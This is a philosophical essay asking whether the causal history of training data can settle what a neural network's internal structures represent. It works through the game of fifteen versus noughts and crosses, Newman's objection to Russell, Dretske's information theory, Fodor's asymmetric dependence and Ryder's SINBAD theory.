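# Can the causal history of training data settle what a neural network's internal structure represents?

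## One structure, many possible targets

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the network on examples and changes the weights a little at a time to make the outputs fit the examples better. Researchers often find activity inside a trained network that is arranged like some part of the world. For instance, words for similar colours produce similar activity. Williams (2025) reviews several such findings in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* and warns against concluding too quickly from the likeness that the network represents colours.

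The step is risky because a pattern of relations that fits one part of the world also fits every other part with the same arrangement. If the network's structure is about one of those parts in particular, something besides the pattern must make it so. Philosophers have long looked to causes for this. A photograph, for example, shows the person who stood before the camera, even if many other people look the same. Applied to a neural network, the idea is that the causal history of its training data determines what its internal structure represents. This is hardest to apply to text-trained models (language models trained only on text), because their only contact with the world is through what people have written.

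### Two games with one transcript

Noughts and crosses gives a case small enough to check by hand. Two players take turns to mark the cells of a three-by-three grid, and whoever first fills a row, a column or a diagonal wins. Number the cells with a magic square, a square in which every line has the same sum:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Each of the square's eight lines sums to 15. Exactly eight sets of three different digits from 1 to 9 have that sum, and each is a line of the square: 1-5-9, 1-6-8, 2-4-9, 2-5-8, 2-6-7, 3-4-8, 3-5-7 and 4-5-6.

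In a second game, which needs no grid, two players take turns picking a digit that nobody has picked yet, and the first to hold three digits summing to 15 wins. The University of Kentucky's *Game of Fifteen* proves that this game is equivalent to noughts and crosses, using a mirror image of the same square. People find the two games very different to play, because they can see a threat at a glance on the grid but have to add to find one among the digits. According to *Number scrabble*, a short account of the digit game, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, used it to demonstrate how much representation matters in design.

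Every legal transcript of one game is a legal transcript of the other, with the same winner at the same move. One example is 5 9 2 8 6 4 7. On the grid, the first player takes the centre, the second takes the left edge, the first takes the top left corner, and the second blocks the diagonal at the bottom right. The first player then takes the top right corner, which threatens two lines. The second blocks one of them, and the first completes the top row. With digits, the first player holds 5 and 2 and needs 8 to make 15, so the second takes it. The first picks 6 and can now reach 15 with either 4 or 7. The second takes 4, and the first takes 7 and wins with 2, 6 and 7.

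Suppose one club plays a game on grids, and a secretary writes down the number of each cell as a player marks it. A second club has never seen a grid and plays by picking digits. If each club plays every legal game once, in numerical order, and sends its transcripts to a laboratory, the laboratory will receive two identical files.

### How the networks come to be identical

Each laboratory pretrains a small language model on its file, meaning that it trains the model to predict the next piece of text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words but here are single digits. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the actual next token, calculates how each weight affected the result, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable.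 It repeats this with other runs of tokens until the predictions stop improving.

If the two laboratories start with the same weights, present the games in the same order and do the same arithmetic, they end with the same weights. No one could tell the resulting networks, here called the grid network and the sum network, apart by examining their weights. Only their histories differ, and the question is whether that difference can make one a model of a grid and the other a model of sums.

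Most chat models also go through fine-tuning, which adjusts a pretrained model using further examples, ratings or rewards. In a common version that Williams describes, human reviewers compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict their preferences, and its predicted ratings guide further changes to the language model's weights. Neither of the two game networks has been fine-tuned.

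Researchers often study a network with a probe, a small model fitted to read a given property off the network's internal activity. For the grid network, a researcher would run many games through it, record the activity after each move, and label each record by whether the first player has taken two cells of the top row with the remaining cell still free. The researcher would then fit the probe to predict the label from the activity alone and test it on new games. If the probe does well, the activity contains enough information to recover the property.

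A different label could mark whether the first player holds two of the digits 2, 6 and 7 while the third is still free. It applies at exactly the same moments as the label about the top row, so both sets of labels yield the same probe, with identical weights. The probe's accuracy, however high, is therefore no evidence that the network represents the grid rather than the sums.

### Isomorphism, target and structural representation

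An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching of the elements of two structures that preserves all the relations in question. The mathematician Max Newman illustrates this in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) with a collection of people. He draws a dot for each person and joins two dots with a line whenever the two people know each other. The dots and the people then have the same structure, although knowing someone is nothing like being joined by a line. In the two games, the isomorphism matches each digit with the cell that contains it, and three digits sum to 15 exactly when their cells form a line.

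A structure's target is the thing or domain it represents. Rival targets are two or more domains that fit the same structure equally well, as the grid and the sums do. A structural representation is an internal structure that represents its target at least partly because relations among its parts mirror relations among the target's parts. The best-known example, which Williams discusses, comes from the rat's hippocampus. Each "place cell" there is most active when the animal is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations strongly excite one another. In several models of route planning, the brain uses these connections to find a short route to a goal.

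The word "partly" matters because few theorists think that a matching is enough by itself, since matchings are so easy to find. In an example from Williams, distances within the activity of a frog's brain might by chance match the distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy, but nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids. The two games are a harder case, because neither candidate is remote and neither fits by chance.

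Choosing the grid as the target still doesn't determine which cell each digit represents. Rotating the grid by a right angle or reflecting it preserves all its lines, so eight ways of matching digits to cells preserve the structure. The digit 5 must go in the centre, because only the centre lies on four lines and only 5 belongs to four of the triples, but 2 could go in any corner.

The choice of target matters mainly because it determines what counts as a mistake. Suppose the first club repaints its boards and swaps the 5 and the 7, so that the top row is now 2, 5, 6. A network that still treats 2, 6 and 7 as a winning line is wrong about the boards but right about the sums. If history makes the grid network a model of the club's boards, then the repainting makes that network wrong but not the sum network, even though the two remain identical.

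### Newman's objection

Newman was writing against Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), which sets out a causal theory of perception. On this theory, a percept, the thing a person is directly aware of, comes at the end of a process that usually starts outside the body. Russell held that we can infer from percepts the structure of the events that cause them, but not the intrinsic character of those events. For example, if someone hears two different notes, two different stimuli have reached the ear. So if the notes form a series from low to high, the stimuli must also form a series in some respect, even if nobody can say what the stimuli are like in themselves. On this view, physics gives knowledge only of the structure of the outside world.

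Any three things can be given the same three-element structure. Suppose the structure consists of 1, 2 and 3, with a relation that holds only from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. We can match a teacup, the Moon and Lake Geneva with 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and define a relation that holds only from the teacup to the Moon and from the Moon to Lake Geneva. The matching is then an isomorphism, so the three things have the structure.

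The choice of things and relation made no difference. Any three things form nine ordered pairs, counting each thing paired with itself, and a relation may include or leave out each pair, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible relations on them. If we know only that some relation gives the teacup, the Moon and the lake a certain structure, we therefore know only that there are three of them. Frigg and Votsis (2011) state the general theorem that, given any structure and any collection with the same number of members, some system of relations on the collection makes it isomorphic to the structure. Russell's claim about the outside world had this form, so if we know only that *some* relation among outside events yields a certain structure, we know only how many events there are.

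*The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* (Kleiner, 2024) faults claims of this kind for requiring their elements to correspond to something in the world, but requiring only that the relation between them exist. The relation is a set of pairs, which exists as long as its members do.

Newman anticipated the objection that the teacup relation is fake and that only real relations should count. He imagined four events named *a*, α, β and γ, and asked for a relation that links *a* to each of the other three and links nothing else. Having names from different alphabets is such a relation. It is trivial, but it is more than a list of pairs. The defender then has to say that only *important* relations count. But since nothing is known about the relations among unperceived events except which events they link, importance would have to be a basic, unanalysable quality of the world, which Newman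 thought absurd.

Others are more confident that restricting which relations count can answer Newman's objection. Frigg and Votsis note that the theorem fails if only natural or physical relations count, though they doubt that anyone has yet satisfactorily distinguished these from the rest. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) gives a version of this answer for language models. It argues that the objection holds only against the bare claim that some relation exists, and that a claim about distances the network actually uses is more specific.

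This restriction seems right, and it rules out the teacup, but it doesn't settle what the two networks represent. The same internal relations drive the predictions in both. Outside the networks, lying on a line and summing to 15 are both legitimate relations, and neither was invented to fit a network. Restricting the relations cuts the candidates from every collection of nine things in the universe to a handful, but that handful includes both the grid and the sums.

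The case also shows that a structural claim can be rich and still leave the target open. In *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, Lutz distinguishes two readings of Newman. On one, structural knowledge is only knowledge of how many objects there are. On the other, it is substantial, and includes how the objects are related but not which objects they are. Someone who studied either network could learn a good deal about eight triples and how they overlap, but not whether the triples were made of cells or digits.

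### Russell's reply

Russell replied to Newman in a letter of 24 April 1928, which Grattan-Guinness (2012) transcribes in *Logic, Topology and Physics*. Russell began by conceding that it was "either false or trivial" to say, as he had, that nothing is known of the physical world except its structure, and he was somewhat ashamed not to have noticed. But he wrote that he had never really meant this, and had always taken for granted that percepts are continuous in space and time with events that nobody perceives. A percept and an unperceived event might share a region of space-time, and a finite number of such overlaps could lead from one end of the universe to the other. People can also perceive this kind of overlap among their own percepts. Russell was now relying on a particular relation between percepts and the events around them, rather than on some relation or other.

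*The Analysis of Matter* already contains this idea, in a passage very close to the puzzle of the two games. Russell remarks that the only systems known for certain to have the mathematical properties of the physical world are built out of numbers. He does not regard matter as an arithmetical structure because matter is connected with perception, so he uses a causal tie to rule out the rival target.

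Newman had ended his article by saying that Russell needed a directly known relation, which he called "causal proximity". But he worried that if we can know one thing about the outside world besides its structure, we might be able to know others too. When Russell's letter came, Newman replied that he was not sure the phrase had a clear enough meaning when applied to events that nobody perceives. Russell admitted that he had not worked out how far the new assumption would protect him from the objection. Twenty years later, as Grattan-Guinness records, he was still insisting that the relation which orders space-time must be known from experience.

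Commentators disagree about whether Russell can answer Newman's objection. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that Russell needed only to assume a correlation between percepts and their causes, and that this assumption lets him answer Newman without giving up the view that physics gives us knowledge only of structure. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) extends the objection to every version of the causal theory of perception.

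Holger Lyre's recent proposal, which Kleiner summarises, develops Russell's answer for brains. Lyre holds that the sense organs carry certain relations of space and time over into relations among neural states, so at least those relations are not open to reinterpretation. The game networks have no sense organs, but their training data does preserve one such relation, order in time, because earlier digits record earlier moves. This is equally true of the data from both clubs.

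### Inferring a structure and linking a state to a thing

Russell used causation in two ways that are easily confused. One was to infer structure in causes from structure in effects. Different percepts imply different stimuli, so some structure in the stimuli corresponds to the structure in the percepts. Anyone who examined the grid network could similarly infer from its eight overlapping triples that something behind its data probably contained eight overlapping triples too. That inference is sound, but it doesn't settle whether the network represents cells or sums, because both fit that description.

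The other use of causal history is to link one particular state to one particular thing. Dennis Stampe's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, is a photograph of one of two identical twins. It looks equally like Judy and Trudy, but it is a picture of Judy because she played the right part in producing it. A defender of history can say the same of the grid network. Marks in particular cells, in a particular clubroom, led the secretary to write particular digits, and in the other town no cells were involved. On this view, it does not matter that nobody could recover this history from the network, just as it does not matter that nobody could tell from the photograph which sister it shows. Hilary Putnam objected that a causal theory is only more theory, as open to reinterpretation as the rest. Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984)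 that the causal relation has to hold but need not be described.

The opposing intuition is that a difference in what the two networks represent would not affect anything they do, because they make the same predictions for the same internal reasons. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the general question of whether a system with the right internal organisation and the wrong history could have genuine content. Someone who thinks it could will be inclined to treat the clubs as irrelevant. The photograph only weakens that inclination, because people use photographs to find out about the person photographed, whereas nobody has yet used either network for anything.

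A causal link also has to be of the right kind. The secretary's glance, the ink, the file and the token are all causes on the path from a mark in the centre cell to a change in the grid network's weights. The sum network's history includes the same file contents and token, and differs only in the earlier steps. An account that traces the history back only as far as the token gives both networks the same target, a pattern in strings of digits, which belongs to neither game.

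Three kinds of tie might help settle what a state represents. The first is information. A state may be about what it carries information about, which for the philosopher Fred Dretske requires a signal to make the fact in question certain, given the background conditions. The second is a chain of reference, an idea central to Saul Kripke's account of names, in which a word passes from those who first applied it to a thing to later users, who refer to the same thing by it. The third is selection history, the part of a system's past in which some process kept or strengthened a state because of what the state did. Selection history offers little basis for assigning the two networks different targets, because pretraining strengthened whatever helped to predict the next digit, and the next digit was the same in both files.

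## A fuel gauge and two tanks: what information can and cannot single out

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) tries to explain meaning in terms of information, which Dretske took to exist in nature whether or not anyone interprets it. Tracks in the snow, for example, carry information about the animals that made them even if nobody looks.

We can test the idea with a yard that has two fuel tanks, A and B. Each is low on half of all days and high on the rest. A wire connects a float in tank A to a needle in the office. The needle points left when A is low and right when A is high. Because the needle has two positions and each tank has two states, structure alone can match the needle to either tank. The question is whether information can make A, rather than B, the tank that the needle represents.

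### When a signal carries information

Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) repeats the book's central definition. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F when the probability that *s* is F is 1 given *r* and *k*, but less than 1 given *k* alone, where *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. If you hear that a chess knight did not move to one square, you learn where it went only if you already know that just one other square was free. Dretske's example of a signal is a fuel gauge, which carries the information that some fuel is left only if the reading makes that certain. In the yard, the chance that A is low is one half before anyone looks at the needle and 1 given that it points left, so a needle pointing left carries the information that A is low.

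The mention of knowledge, *k*, is awkward in a theory meant to explain how states like knowledge get their content. Dretske thought that applying the definition repeatedly would eliminate *k*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives a later version that drops *k* and assumes only that certain background conditions hold.

The probabilities have to reflect a lawful dependence, not luck. If a thermometer in one room reads 72°F and the room next door happens to be at 72°F too, the thermometer carries information only about its own room, because it would have read the same whatever the temperature next door. Likewise, if tank B matched tank A every day for a year by coincidence, the needle would still carry no information about B.

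Carrying information is also different from being an effect. Collins (2009) retells two of Dretske's cases in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*. Two television sets tuned to one station carry information about each other, though neither affects the other. A boy who cries "wolf" at random may on one occasion cry because he sees a wolf, but his cry carries no information about wolves. So a complete record of what caused what doesn't determine what information a signal carries, because that also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. This complicates any attempt to use information to link a network to its causal history.

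Dretske also held that information survives perfect copying. By his xerox principle, if event A carries the information that B happened, and B carries the information that C happened, then A also carries the information that C happened. Suppose a clerk writes down the needle's position each morning and a colleague photocopies the log. If neither makes a mistake, a low reading on the photocopy carries the information that the tank was low.

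The principle is one of Dretske's reasons for demanding a probability of 1. Suppose 90 per cent were enough. A log that is right about the tank 91 per cent of the time would carry information about the tank, and a copy that matches the log 91 per cent of the time would carry information about the log. But if the errors are independent, the copy matches the tank only about 84 per cent of the time, so it would not carry information about the tank. A lower threshold would also allow a signal to carry the information that A is low and the information that B is low without carrying the information that both are. And any such threshold would be arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, even though the probability is 94 per cent.

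The philosopher Suppes objected in *Probability and information* that hardly any real signal meets this standard. Particle counters miss some particles and register others that were never there, and physicists have reported the expected error of their measurements since the nineteenth century. On his view, we should expect information to be lost gradually along a chain of copies, and people plan for it. This seems right about instruments, and it applies even more to text, where people copy one another's mistakes. But the strict definition is still useful, because we can ask both whether a signal makes something certain and how much it reduces our uncertainty.

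### The needle and the second tank

Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, from which Dretske started, measures information in bits. Settling which of two equally likely things happened takes 1 bit, and settling how a die fell takes about 2.6. If the chance that a tank is low is *p*, the uncertainty about it is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

which is 1 bit when *p* is one half and 0 when *p* is 0 or 1. The mutual information between the needle and a tank is the average amount by which reading the needle reduces this uncertainty. Before anyone looks, the uncertainty about each tank is 1 bit. The needle removes all of it for A, so it always carries 1 bit about A. What it carries about B depends on how the tanks are related.

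If B varies independently of A, the chance that B is low is still one half after the reading. The needle carries 0 bits about B, so information singles out A.

Suppose that one lorry usually fills both tanks on the same round, so that they agree on 90 per cent of days. When the needle points left, the chance that B is low is 0.9. The remaining uncertainty about B is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits, so the needle carries about 0.53 bits about B, which is still less than it carries about A. On Dretske's strict definition, the needle does not carry the information that B is low at all, because it never makes this certain.

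Finally, suppose a pipe joins the tanks and keeps the fuel in both at the same level. A needle pointing left now makes it certain that both A and B are low. The needle carries 1 bit about each tank, so the amount of information still cannot single out either one.

Dretske expected signals to carry several pieces of information at once. For example, a signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. As Collins explains, Dretske therefore took a signal's content to be the most specific piece of information it carries, which here is "square", because a thing can be a rectangle without being a square. This doesn't help in the pipe case, where neither tank can be low without the other, so "A is low" is no more specific than "B is low".

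Mutual information has another limit, which shows up if we reverse tank B.

| How B relates to A | Chance that B is low when the needle points left | Information about A | Information about B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Agrees on 90% of days | 90% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Disagrees on 90% of days | 10% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Always agrees | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Always disagrees | 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

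If a pump moved a single load of fuel back and forth between the tanks, one would always be high when the other was low. The needle would then carry as much information about B as it does when a pipe keeps the tanks level, but pointing left would now go with a high level in B. Swapping the labels "low" and "high" never changes mutual information, because the formula uses only the probabilities of the outcomes, not their names. So the number of bits can pick out a variable, such as the level of tank A, but only the conditional probabilities in the second column can determine which needle position means which level.

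These two jobs correspond to a distinction in Dretske's *Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (1984) between the topic of a representation and its comment. A fuel gauge's topic is the tank, and its comment might be that the tank is half full. Dretske thought there was no real dispute about either, because the gauge's construction and the laws governing it reveal both. That is plausible when there is one tank, but with a pipe and two tanks, the comment is clear and the probabilities don't determine which tank is the topic.

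### Choosing the background conditions

The answer changes again if the pipe has a valve. As long as the valve stays open, the needle carries 1 bit about B. If someone might close it, a needle pointing left no longer guarantees that B is low, and the needle again carries more information about A than about B. So A and B tie only if we treat the open valve as fixed.

Dretske knew that all claims about information depend on choices like this. A voltmeter's pointer carries information about a voltage only if we set aside the possibility that its spring has weakened or that a prankster is moving the pointer. He called the conditions we hold fixed "channel conditions". Without them, he argued, nothing would carry information, just as no pocket would be empty if dust and air molecules counted as contents. He admitted that deciding what is stable enough to count as a channel condition is partly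 pragmatic, but he thought our ordinary notion of knowledge is pragmatic in the same way.

Collins thinks this admission defeats Dretske's project. To say that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, we have to ignore gusts of wind, passing asteroids and endless other possibilities. In his view, we use judgement to decide what to ignore, and different judgements give different probabilities. If so, a theory that uses those probabilities to explain how minds can judge assumes what it is supposed to explain. Collins doesn't think this undermines statistics in science, because scientists aren't trying to explain judgement.

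Dretske's reply, as Collins reports it, is that a channel counts as one because it is reliable, whether or not anyone knows it. This leaves open the range of circumstances in which it must be reliable, and Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, gives a case where the facts don't seem to settle that range. Monarch butterflies taste foul, and birds learn to avoid them. Viceroy butterflies look much the same. Where there are no viceroys, the state that makes a bird avoid a butterfly indicates a monarch, but where viceroys are common, it indicates a monarch or a viceroy. If viceroys become gradually rarer from one end of a territory to the other, Stich sees no principled way to say where the state begins to indicate monarchs alone.

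The difficulty is manageable for the tanks. Once we specify which valve positions count, the conditional probabilities are fixed, regardless of anyone's opinion. But a claim that a state carries information about one thing rather than another is incomplete until it specifies a range of situations, and the choice of range can determine the result.

### How a state can be false

If a fuel gauge's float sticks at the top of an empty tank, the needle still points to full. On Dretske's definition, the needle then carries no information that the tank is full, because the tank is empty. He held that false information isn't a kind of information, just as a decoy duck isn't a kind of duck. But beliefs can be false, so a theory of belief needs more than information in this sense.

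Dretske's solution was to distinguish a type of state from its particular occurrences. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use it to carry that information, and it means water even where a mapmaker has printed it over dry land by mistake. In a mind, learning gives a type of state its meaning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects the child's guesses, until some internal state responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later points at an aeroplane and says "bird", that state has occurred without the information it developed to carry, and the child is wrong.

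Critics quickly objected to this learning period. Collins reports that Barry Loewer, Jerry Fodor and Robert Cummins saw no clear line between learning and using what one has learned. Cummins added that real learners make mistakes throughout the learning period. At least the first objection does not apply to neural networks, since developers can stop adjusting a network's weights at a definite time.

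Fodor had another objection that does apply to networks. Suppose no aeroplane flew over during the lessons, but the child would have said "bird" if one had. Information depends on what would have happened as well as on what did, so the child's state never carried the information that something was a bird, only that it was a bird or an aeroplane. The child's later remark about the aeroplane is then true rather than mistaken. We could answer that the teacher meant the child to learn about birds, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this explains the content of one mind by the content of another.

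Dretske can't easily count only the lessons that actually took place, because he needs other possibilities himself. Every sample of water in a child's lessons contains oxygen atoms, so he has to explain why the child doesn't learn to recognise oxygen instead. He answers that we could test the child with rust or air, which also contain oxygen, and the child wouldn't call them water. It is hard to see how he could count what the child would do with rust, which gives the answer he wants, but ignore what the child would do with an aeroplane.

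Fodor called this difficulty the disjunction problem. If both birds and aeroplanes can cause a state, why does it mean "bird" rather than "bird or aeroplane"? In *Misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part I*, a dialogue for people who study the insides of neural networks, one speaker observes that many of them start with mutual information and causation, as the philosophers did, and face the same problem. One reader replied with a test based on prediction. If a "horse" state occurs when someone sees a cow at night, the test is what that person expects to see by torchlight. Someone who confidently expects a horse has made a mistake, while someone who expects either animal has a state that means "horse or cow at night". This works well when the rival contents lead to different expectations, but the grid network and the sum network predict the same next digit in every position.

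### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution was to ask which causal links depend on which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theory says that a state means *dog* if three conditions hold:

- It is a law that dogs cause the state.
- If anything else causes the state, that link depends on the link from dogs, and the link from dogs does not depend on it in return.
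- The dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the link from dogs would break the others at once.

A fox can cause the state only because people sometimes mistake foxes for dogs. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but dogs could still cause it after people learned to tell the two animals apart.

Applied to the yard, this singles out tank A, which mutual information can't do. With the pipe open, a fall in tank B also moves the needle. If we close the pipe, B no longer affects the needle but A still does, whereas if we cut the wire, neither tank affects it. B's link to the needle depends on A's, and not the other way round, so the needle represents A.

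Unfortunately, the same reasoning also applies to A. If we disconnect the float and send a current down the wire ourselves, the needle still moves. The tank's link to the needle therefore depends on the current's link to the needle, so the needle seems to represent the current. This is the distality problem, the question of why a state should represent a distant cause rather than a nearer one in the same causal chain.

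Another objection is that some causes don't depend on the favoured link at all. A finger can push the needle whether or not the tank can move it, and an electrode can presumably trigger a brain state whether or not dogs can. There is also a problem when nobody can tell two things apart. Jade is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Before chemists could distinguish them, neither could have lost its power to cause the thought "jade" without the other losing it too, so the dependence ran both ways and the theory gave no answer. The theory may also be circular. In the yard, pipes and wires explain why one link depends on another. But the obvious reason why the fox link depends on the dog link is that the person takes the fox for a dog, and that already assumes the state means *dog*.

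Fodor's theory also doesn't suit a defender of causal history. Slater points out in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Fodor relies on dependencies at a single time, while Dretske relies on how a state acquired its job, and argues that neither theory achieves what its author hoped. If we fed the grid network transcripts from the club that plays with digits, it would respond exactly as the sum network does. A theory based only on present dependencies would therefore treat the two networks alike, whatever their pasts.

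### What a state was recruited to do

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske gave history a larger role. As Stich describes the theory, an internal state first indicates a condition, meaning that the state occurs only when the condition holds. Learning then connects the state to a movement because the movement is useful when the condition holds. From then on, the state has the function of indicating that condition, and for Dretske a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state can misrepresent because it can fail to perform its function, as a heart can fail to pump.

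Recruitment might single out one of the two tanks even with the pipe open. Suppose the yard has a generator that draws its fuel from tank A. The manager fits a relay that orders more fuel whenever the needle points left, and keeps the relay because the generator has stopped cutting out. The needle indicated both levels equally well, so the amount of information gives no reason to choose between them. But the level in A kept the generator running, and B mattered only through A, so the history of recruitment gives a reason to choose A.

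Stich doubts that such reasons lead to a single content. He describes a rat in a box where pressing a bar sometimes delivers food. When the experimenter closes one switch, a light comes on and a second switch connects the bar to the food dispenser. The rat learns to press the bar when the light is on. The internal state that makes it press indicates that the light is on, that each switch is closed, and that pressing the bar will now produce food. Stich can't tell which of these the state has the function of indicating, and Dretske offers no analysis of function that would settle it. It is just as unclear whether the needle's job is to indicate that A is low, that the generator will soon stop, or that an order placed now will prevent a breakdown.

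*Explaining Behavior* also has the problem with the viceroys, because a state has to indicate something before it can be recruited to indicate it. *Indication and adaptation* (1992) concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though in ways that suggest how a better theory might work. Recruitment can't distinguish between the two game networks, because their pretraining was the same, but fine-tuned models have a richer history of selection.

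### Choosing the strongest correlation

Other philosophers dropped the requirement of certainty but still used statistics to define representation. In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher (2004) restates his 2001 theory, on which a state represents something if that thing causes it and the state has more mutual information with that thing than with any competitor. Error is then an ordinary result of noisy processing. A fox can occasionally cause a state that usually occurs with cats, and the state still represents cats.

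Usher says that to find out what a state represents, we should compare how likely the state is given each candidate. Comparing how likely each candidate is given the state would give the wrong answer for a nervous animal. Suppose danger is present in 10 of every 1,000 moments, and the animal's alarm state occurs in all 10 but also in 99 of the 990 safe ones. Of its 109 alarms, 99 are false, so an alarm usually goes with safety. But the chance of an alarm is 100 per cent when there is danger and only 10 per cent when there isn't, so by Usher's test the alarm state represents danger.

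Usher's theory singles out tank A when tank B's level varies independently of A's or matches it on only 90 per cent of days. If the levels match because the same lorry serves both tanks, B doesn't cause the needle's position, so Usher's causal condition rules B out however much information the needle carries about it. But when the pipe is open, both tanks affect the needle and it carries equal information about each, so the theory singles out neither.

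The theory also makes the past less important than it may seem. Usher describes monkey brain cells that responded to cats after one round of training and to long-legged animals after another. On his view, such a cell now represents long-legged animals because it now correlates with them, even if it correlated with cats for longer. He accepts that two creatures who sort things the same way mean the same by their words, even if their surroundings have always differed. The two game networks sort transcripts in exactly the same way, so his view gives little support to the idea that their different histories give them different contents.

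### Rivals that can vary apart

Two tanks can have the same structure even if their fuel levels don't change together. A gauge that is isomorphic to one is then isomorphic to the other, because isomorphism concerns the pattern of possible states. Information can sometimes still distinguish the tanks, because it depends on which states of the gauge and each tank occur together.

Information can't single out one of two targets if they match in every situation in the chosen range. If each state of one target occurs exactly when the corresponding state of the other does, then every conditional probability involving one equals the corresponding probability for the other, and no signal can carry more information about one than about the other. For information to favour one target, the two must be able to differ in at least some of those situations. They need not have differed during learning, as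 Dretske's test with rust shows.

The state must also follow one rival more closely than the other when the two differ. Even if two tanks vary independently, a needle connected to both that points left only when both are low carries about 0.31 bits of information about each tank.

Suppose each game network now reads new transcripts from its own club. The second club has no grids, so nothing in the sum network carries information about marks in cells. In the grid network, as long as the numbers painted on the boards stay the same, the state that occurs when a player has 2, 6 and 7 makes it certain both that this player has filled the top row and that the player's numbers sum to 15. Information therefore can't single out either the grid or the sums unless the club might repaint its boards. If the 5 and the 7 were swapped, a player with 2, 6 and 7 would still have a total of 15 but would no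 longer have a line, so the state would carry more information about the sums than about the grid, even though the training data came from grids. No other choice of situations would reverse this, because marks in cells affect the network only through the digits that the secretary writes, so its states can never carry more information about the cells than about the digits.

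## A machine that builds models: letting the source fix the target

A scale model of an aeroplane has the same shape as every aeroplane of that type. To decide which one it is a model of, we ask which aeroplane its maker copied, rather than measuring how much information the model carries about each. Several philosophers have applied this idea to brains. In their theories, history determines which part of the world an internal structure represents, and the structure determines how it represents that part.

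The philosopher Dan Ryder has worked on such a theory since his dissertation, *Neurosemantics* (2002). *On thinking of kinds* (Ryder, 2006) explains it through an imaginary machine.

### The automatic scale modeller

The machine takes in an object, makes a mould of it, shrinks the mould, fills it with something that hardens, and ejects a small copy. Suppose someone lets the machine wander about copying whatever it comes across, and one of those objects is the *Spirit of St. Louis*, the aeroplane in which Charles Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic. Although nobody intended to make a model of that aeroplane, the copy is a model of it, and not of another with the same shape, because it is the one that went into the machine. Ryder calls the aeroplane the model's template.

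On his view, a model represents a thing only if its function is to be isomorphic to that thing. A rock that happens to be shaped like the *Spirit of St. Louis* has no such function, so it isn't a model of anything. Natural selection can give parts of the brain their functions, but it can't have given anyone a model of the rules of chess, which people have to learn. The scale modeller shows how a new function could arise without natural selection or a specific intention. The machine's general function is to copy whatever enters it, and each copy inherits the narrower function of matching the object it was copied from.

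What a model represents depends on the machine's design principles as well as on the template. If the copy's density happened to match the aeroplane's at every point, the copy would still not represent the aeroplane's density, because the machine is designed to copy only shape. For the same reason, Ryder says, a black-and-white television doesn't correctly represent the colour of a zebra. Ryder uses this to answer Newman's objection that some relation or other will always fit, since only the relations that the machine copies count.

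The design also determines which causes affect what the copy is a model of. A rock that falls in through the exit and leaves a lump on the copy has helped to shape it, but not by the route the design provides. The copy is still a model of the aeroplane, though an inaccurate one, and not a model of the rock.

### How a brain cell could find what lies behind its inputs

Ryder thinks the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is a machine of this kind, except that it copies regularities instead of shapes. *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, a defence of the theory, compares the resulting model to an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system. If you turn the model Earth to where Earth will be in two months, the gears move the model Venus to where Venus will be then.

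Ryder and the neuroscientist Oleg Favorov proposed a mechanism by which the cortex could build such models, called SINBAD, for "Set of INteracting BAckpropagating Dendrites". It concerns pyramidal cells, which make up 70 to 80 per cent of the neurons in the cortex. Dendrites are the branches through which a neuron receives signals. Each main dendrite combines its inputs and passes activity on to the cell body, and the cell's output depends on what all its dendrites contribute. According to the theory, each dendrite keeps adjusting the strength of its connections until it contributes as much as the others.

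Suppose a cell has two main dendrites, one connected to a detector for green balls and the other to a detector for whistles. If a ball and a whistle occur together by chance, each dendrite contributes 40 units of activity and neither connection changes. If only a ball occurs next time, one dendrite contributes 40 units and the other none, so the connection from the ball detector weakens. No adjustment will make the dendrites match reliably, because balls and whistles are unrelated.

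Suppose the ball dendrite also receives a connection from a beak detector, and the whistle dendrite receives one from a feather detector. Beaks and feathers usually occur together, so strengthening these connections brings the dendrites' activity into agreement, and the connections for balls and whistles fade away. The cell now responds to birds, although it never received a direct signal that a bird was present. Beaks and feathers occur together because birds share an evolutionary history. Ryder calls whatever explains why several properties occur together a source of correlation. It could be a kind of animal, a substance such as water, a type of tool or a single individual.

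The dendrites can also match on more complicated combinations. If one responds to an image of either a bird or George Washington, but not both, and the other responds to round, silvery things, the cell will come to respond to American quarters.

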